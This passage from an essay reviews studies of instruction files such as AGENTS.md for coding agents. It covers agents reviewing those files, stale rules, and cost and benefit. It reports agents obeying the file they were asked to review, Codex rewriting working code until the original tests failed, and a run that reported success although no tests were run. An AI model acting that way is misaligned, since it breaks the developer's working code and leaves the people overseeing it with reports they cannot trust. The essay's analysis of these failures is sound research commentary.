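Together the three matched only 6.9%. Stronger models have appeared since, and they might do better.

The score measures agreement with particular people, so an agent gets no credit for a valid concern that none of them raised, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It would help to know how many of the original reviewers' concerns a second human reviewer would have raised. That share might also be low, especially for missing content, since there are many things a file could sensibly include. Physicians who reviewed the same radiotherapy plans mostly flagged different organs.

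The results for formatting also suggest that something besides poor judgement lowered the scores. AI reviewers comment on formatting constantly, yet OpenCode matched only 2 of the 76 human concerns about it, and the other two agents matched none. The agents ran their built-in review commands on the whole pull request, so they may have concentrated on the code. Almost a third of Codex's reviews were very short and did not engage with the instructions. However, the researchers cite a benchmark of ordinary code review in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems, so comparing reviews with a fixed list does not always produce scores this low.

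Human reviewers know things that no repository contains, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they argue that the agents' access to the repository rules out missing context as an explanation for their misses. Codex recommended keeping support for an old version of Python and adding instructions for graphics processors, when the author had decided against both. If the author announced this only in the discussion, Codex had no access to those decisions. In another case, two agents told the author that Java 25 was the latest release with long-term support. The researchers call this a fabrication because a human had confirmed at the time that it was Java 21. However, Java 25 became a long-term support release in September 2025, so the agents were probably applying newer information to an older change.

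Other misses are harder to excuse because an agent with access to the repository could have checked some of them. Humans flagged 38 references to files, commands or practices that never existed in the project, and the agents flagged none of these. OpenCode even praised one file for its correct folder structure, although a human had pointed out that the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

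### An agent that obeys what it should check

Such misses may occur because the reviewing agent loads the proposed instruction file as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues report that in several cases agents obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain why agents might follow an outdated instruction file over the code. Claude Code and Codex pass the instruction file to the model as part of a user's message, but the model sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot take control. This defence is sensible, but it gives an unreviewed instruction file more authority than the code that could show it to be wrong.

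For example, one pull request in the study of reviews contained an instruction for agents to build the program with a version of the Go programming language that did not exist yet. A reviewing agent that loads this line is instructed to use that version, when it should be checking whether the version exists. If the agent then notices that the code uses an older version, it may conclude that the code is wrong. A team could have the agent load the last approved instruction file and treat the proposed one as text to review. That should reduce the problem, though the agent would still lack any knowledge the team had never written down.

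### Whether the files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known evidence against instruction files. The study tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried every task with no file, a model-generated file, and the developers' file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance.

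Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%. For the developers' files, the costs listed for each agent imply an average rise of about 19%. The agents took the files into account. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost.

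However, these tasks hardly needed unwritten knowledge. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model write a detailed description of each task, including a precise specification. The model could see the developers' actual solution while it wrote, but was told not to reveal it. Another model wrote tests that any correct solution to the described task should pass. This is a reasonable way to make a fair benchmark, but it means the task itself includes what a colleague might have had to explain. An agent that imported a forbidden library could also pass, as long as the program behaved correctly.

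The experiment therefore shows that a general guide to a repository does little to help an agent that has a precise specification. It provides much less evidence about a rule like the ban on MUI. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for specifying unusual practices, and recommend leaving out anything already in the project's documentation.

The extra cost is also small compared with the cost of a developer's time. For Claude Code, the developers' files raised the average cost of a task by 15 cents, from $1.15 to $1.30. If a developer's time costs a dollar a minute and correcting a broken convention takes ten minutes, the file covers its extra cost if it prevents one correction in about 67 tasks.

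Later results are similar when researchers measure success with tests. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three repositories. The files made no measurable difference to correctness, although the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents made design or implementation mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent could not work out.

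The instruction file in one of Khatri's repositories warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, the kind of fact a developer learns by running them. When the warning was always in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 times without it, and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only a few tasks, so the differences could be due to chance.

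The effect is much clearer when researchers measure the choice that a rule is about. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Mohammadi and others in which agents chose between ways of writing code. Agents made the preferred choice every time when the file contained a good standard, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the file prescribed a worse practice. The experimenters constructed these conflicts, so the percentages would not apply to ordinary work.

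*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) studies real repositories whose developers had adopted coding agents. Development sped up whether or not the team had committed instructions for its agents, but almost all of the loss in quality occurred in repositories without them. However, the paper notes that more disciplined teams may both write these files and take more care over their code.

### Rules that are no longer true, or not yet true

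Agents that follow good rules will also follow outdated ones. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Treude and Baltes report that 23% of 356 repositories had instruction files with possible references to code that no longer exists. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the file and folder locations in such files are wrong. The two figures are compatible because a single bad reference, even in a long file, is enough to include a repository in the 23%.

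Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. They then had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, and in 17 of those runs the changed code no longer passed the project's original tests.

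Xu and Wu's remedy is to add a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each conflict. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, and the rewriting stopped.

But the remedy assumes that the code is right and the file is out of date, when in the MUI case the code is what needs to change. An agent that followed the existing code would see 132 imports of MUI and add another. Such rules are fairly common. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that 33 rules were broken from the start, and 26 of these had been broken only by code older than the project's first instruction file. Several described a move away from a library, so the developers were apparently recording the design they wanted. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking these rules as goals and listing the current exceptions. An agent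 could then tell a migration from an outdated convention, which it cannot do by comparing the file with the code.

Some outdated lines in instruction files do no visible damage. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real examples, including a test command that pointed to a folder the developers had since moved. Agents fixed nearly every bug whether the line was outdated, corrected or absent. But with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra steps per run, a third more than with the corrected one. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, although the system reported success. The researchers detected no extra effort in the other two cases. Across all 732 runs, no agent repaired the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

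### Who does the writing

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that each decision a team documents for its agents turns a recurring review burden into a one-time effort. This describes well what a team gains from the rule about MUI, but somebody still has to notice when the rule stops being true, and the person doing the work is often not the one who benefits.

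Suppose the reviewer needs 20 minutes to write and check the rule, and each repetition of the mistake would take 10 minutes from whoever catches it. If each of six developers would otherwise face it once a month, the team recovers the time in ten days, but the reviewer alone needs two months to recover hers. If she is busy, she can reasonably correct the plan and move on, even though the team would be better off if she wrote the rule. A manager can change this by making rule writing part of the review.

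Agents can take over some of the upkeep. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code from its agents. It now has agents that look for departures from its recorded principles, and another that searches for outdated documentation and proposes corrections. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a simpler tool, which warns the agent at the start of a session if developers have changed part of the code without updating its description. The project's developer had seen an outdated description lead an agent to use a part of the code that was due for removal. Such a tool would miss changes outside the code, such as a change in a supplier's contract or in another team's network policy.

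People can judge an old rule more easily if they know why it exists. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) notes that written rules don't normally link to the code or evidence behind them. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason. The rule about MUI is better than most, because a later developer can see from "we are actively removing it" what to check. By early 2026, the number of MUI imports had fallen from 132 to 74. Once it reaches zero, the team can enforce the ban with a linter, without listing exceptions, and delete the line from the instruction file.
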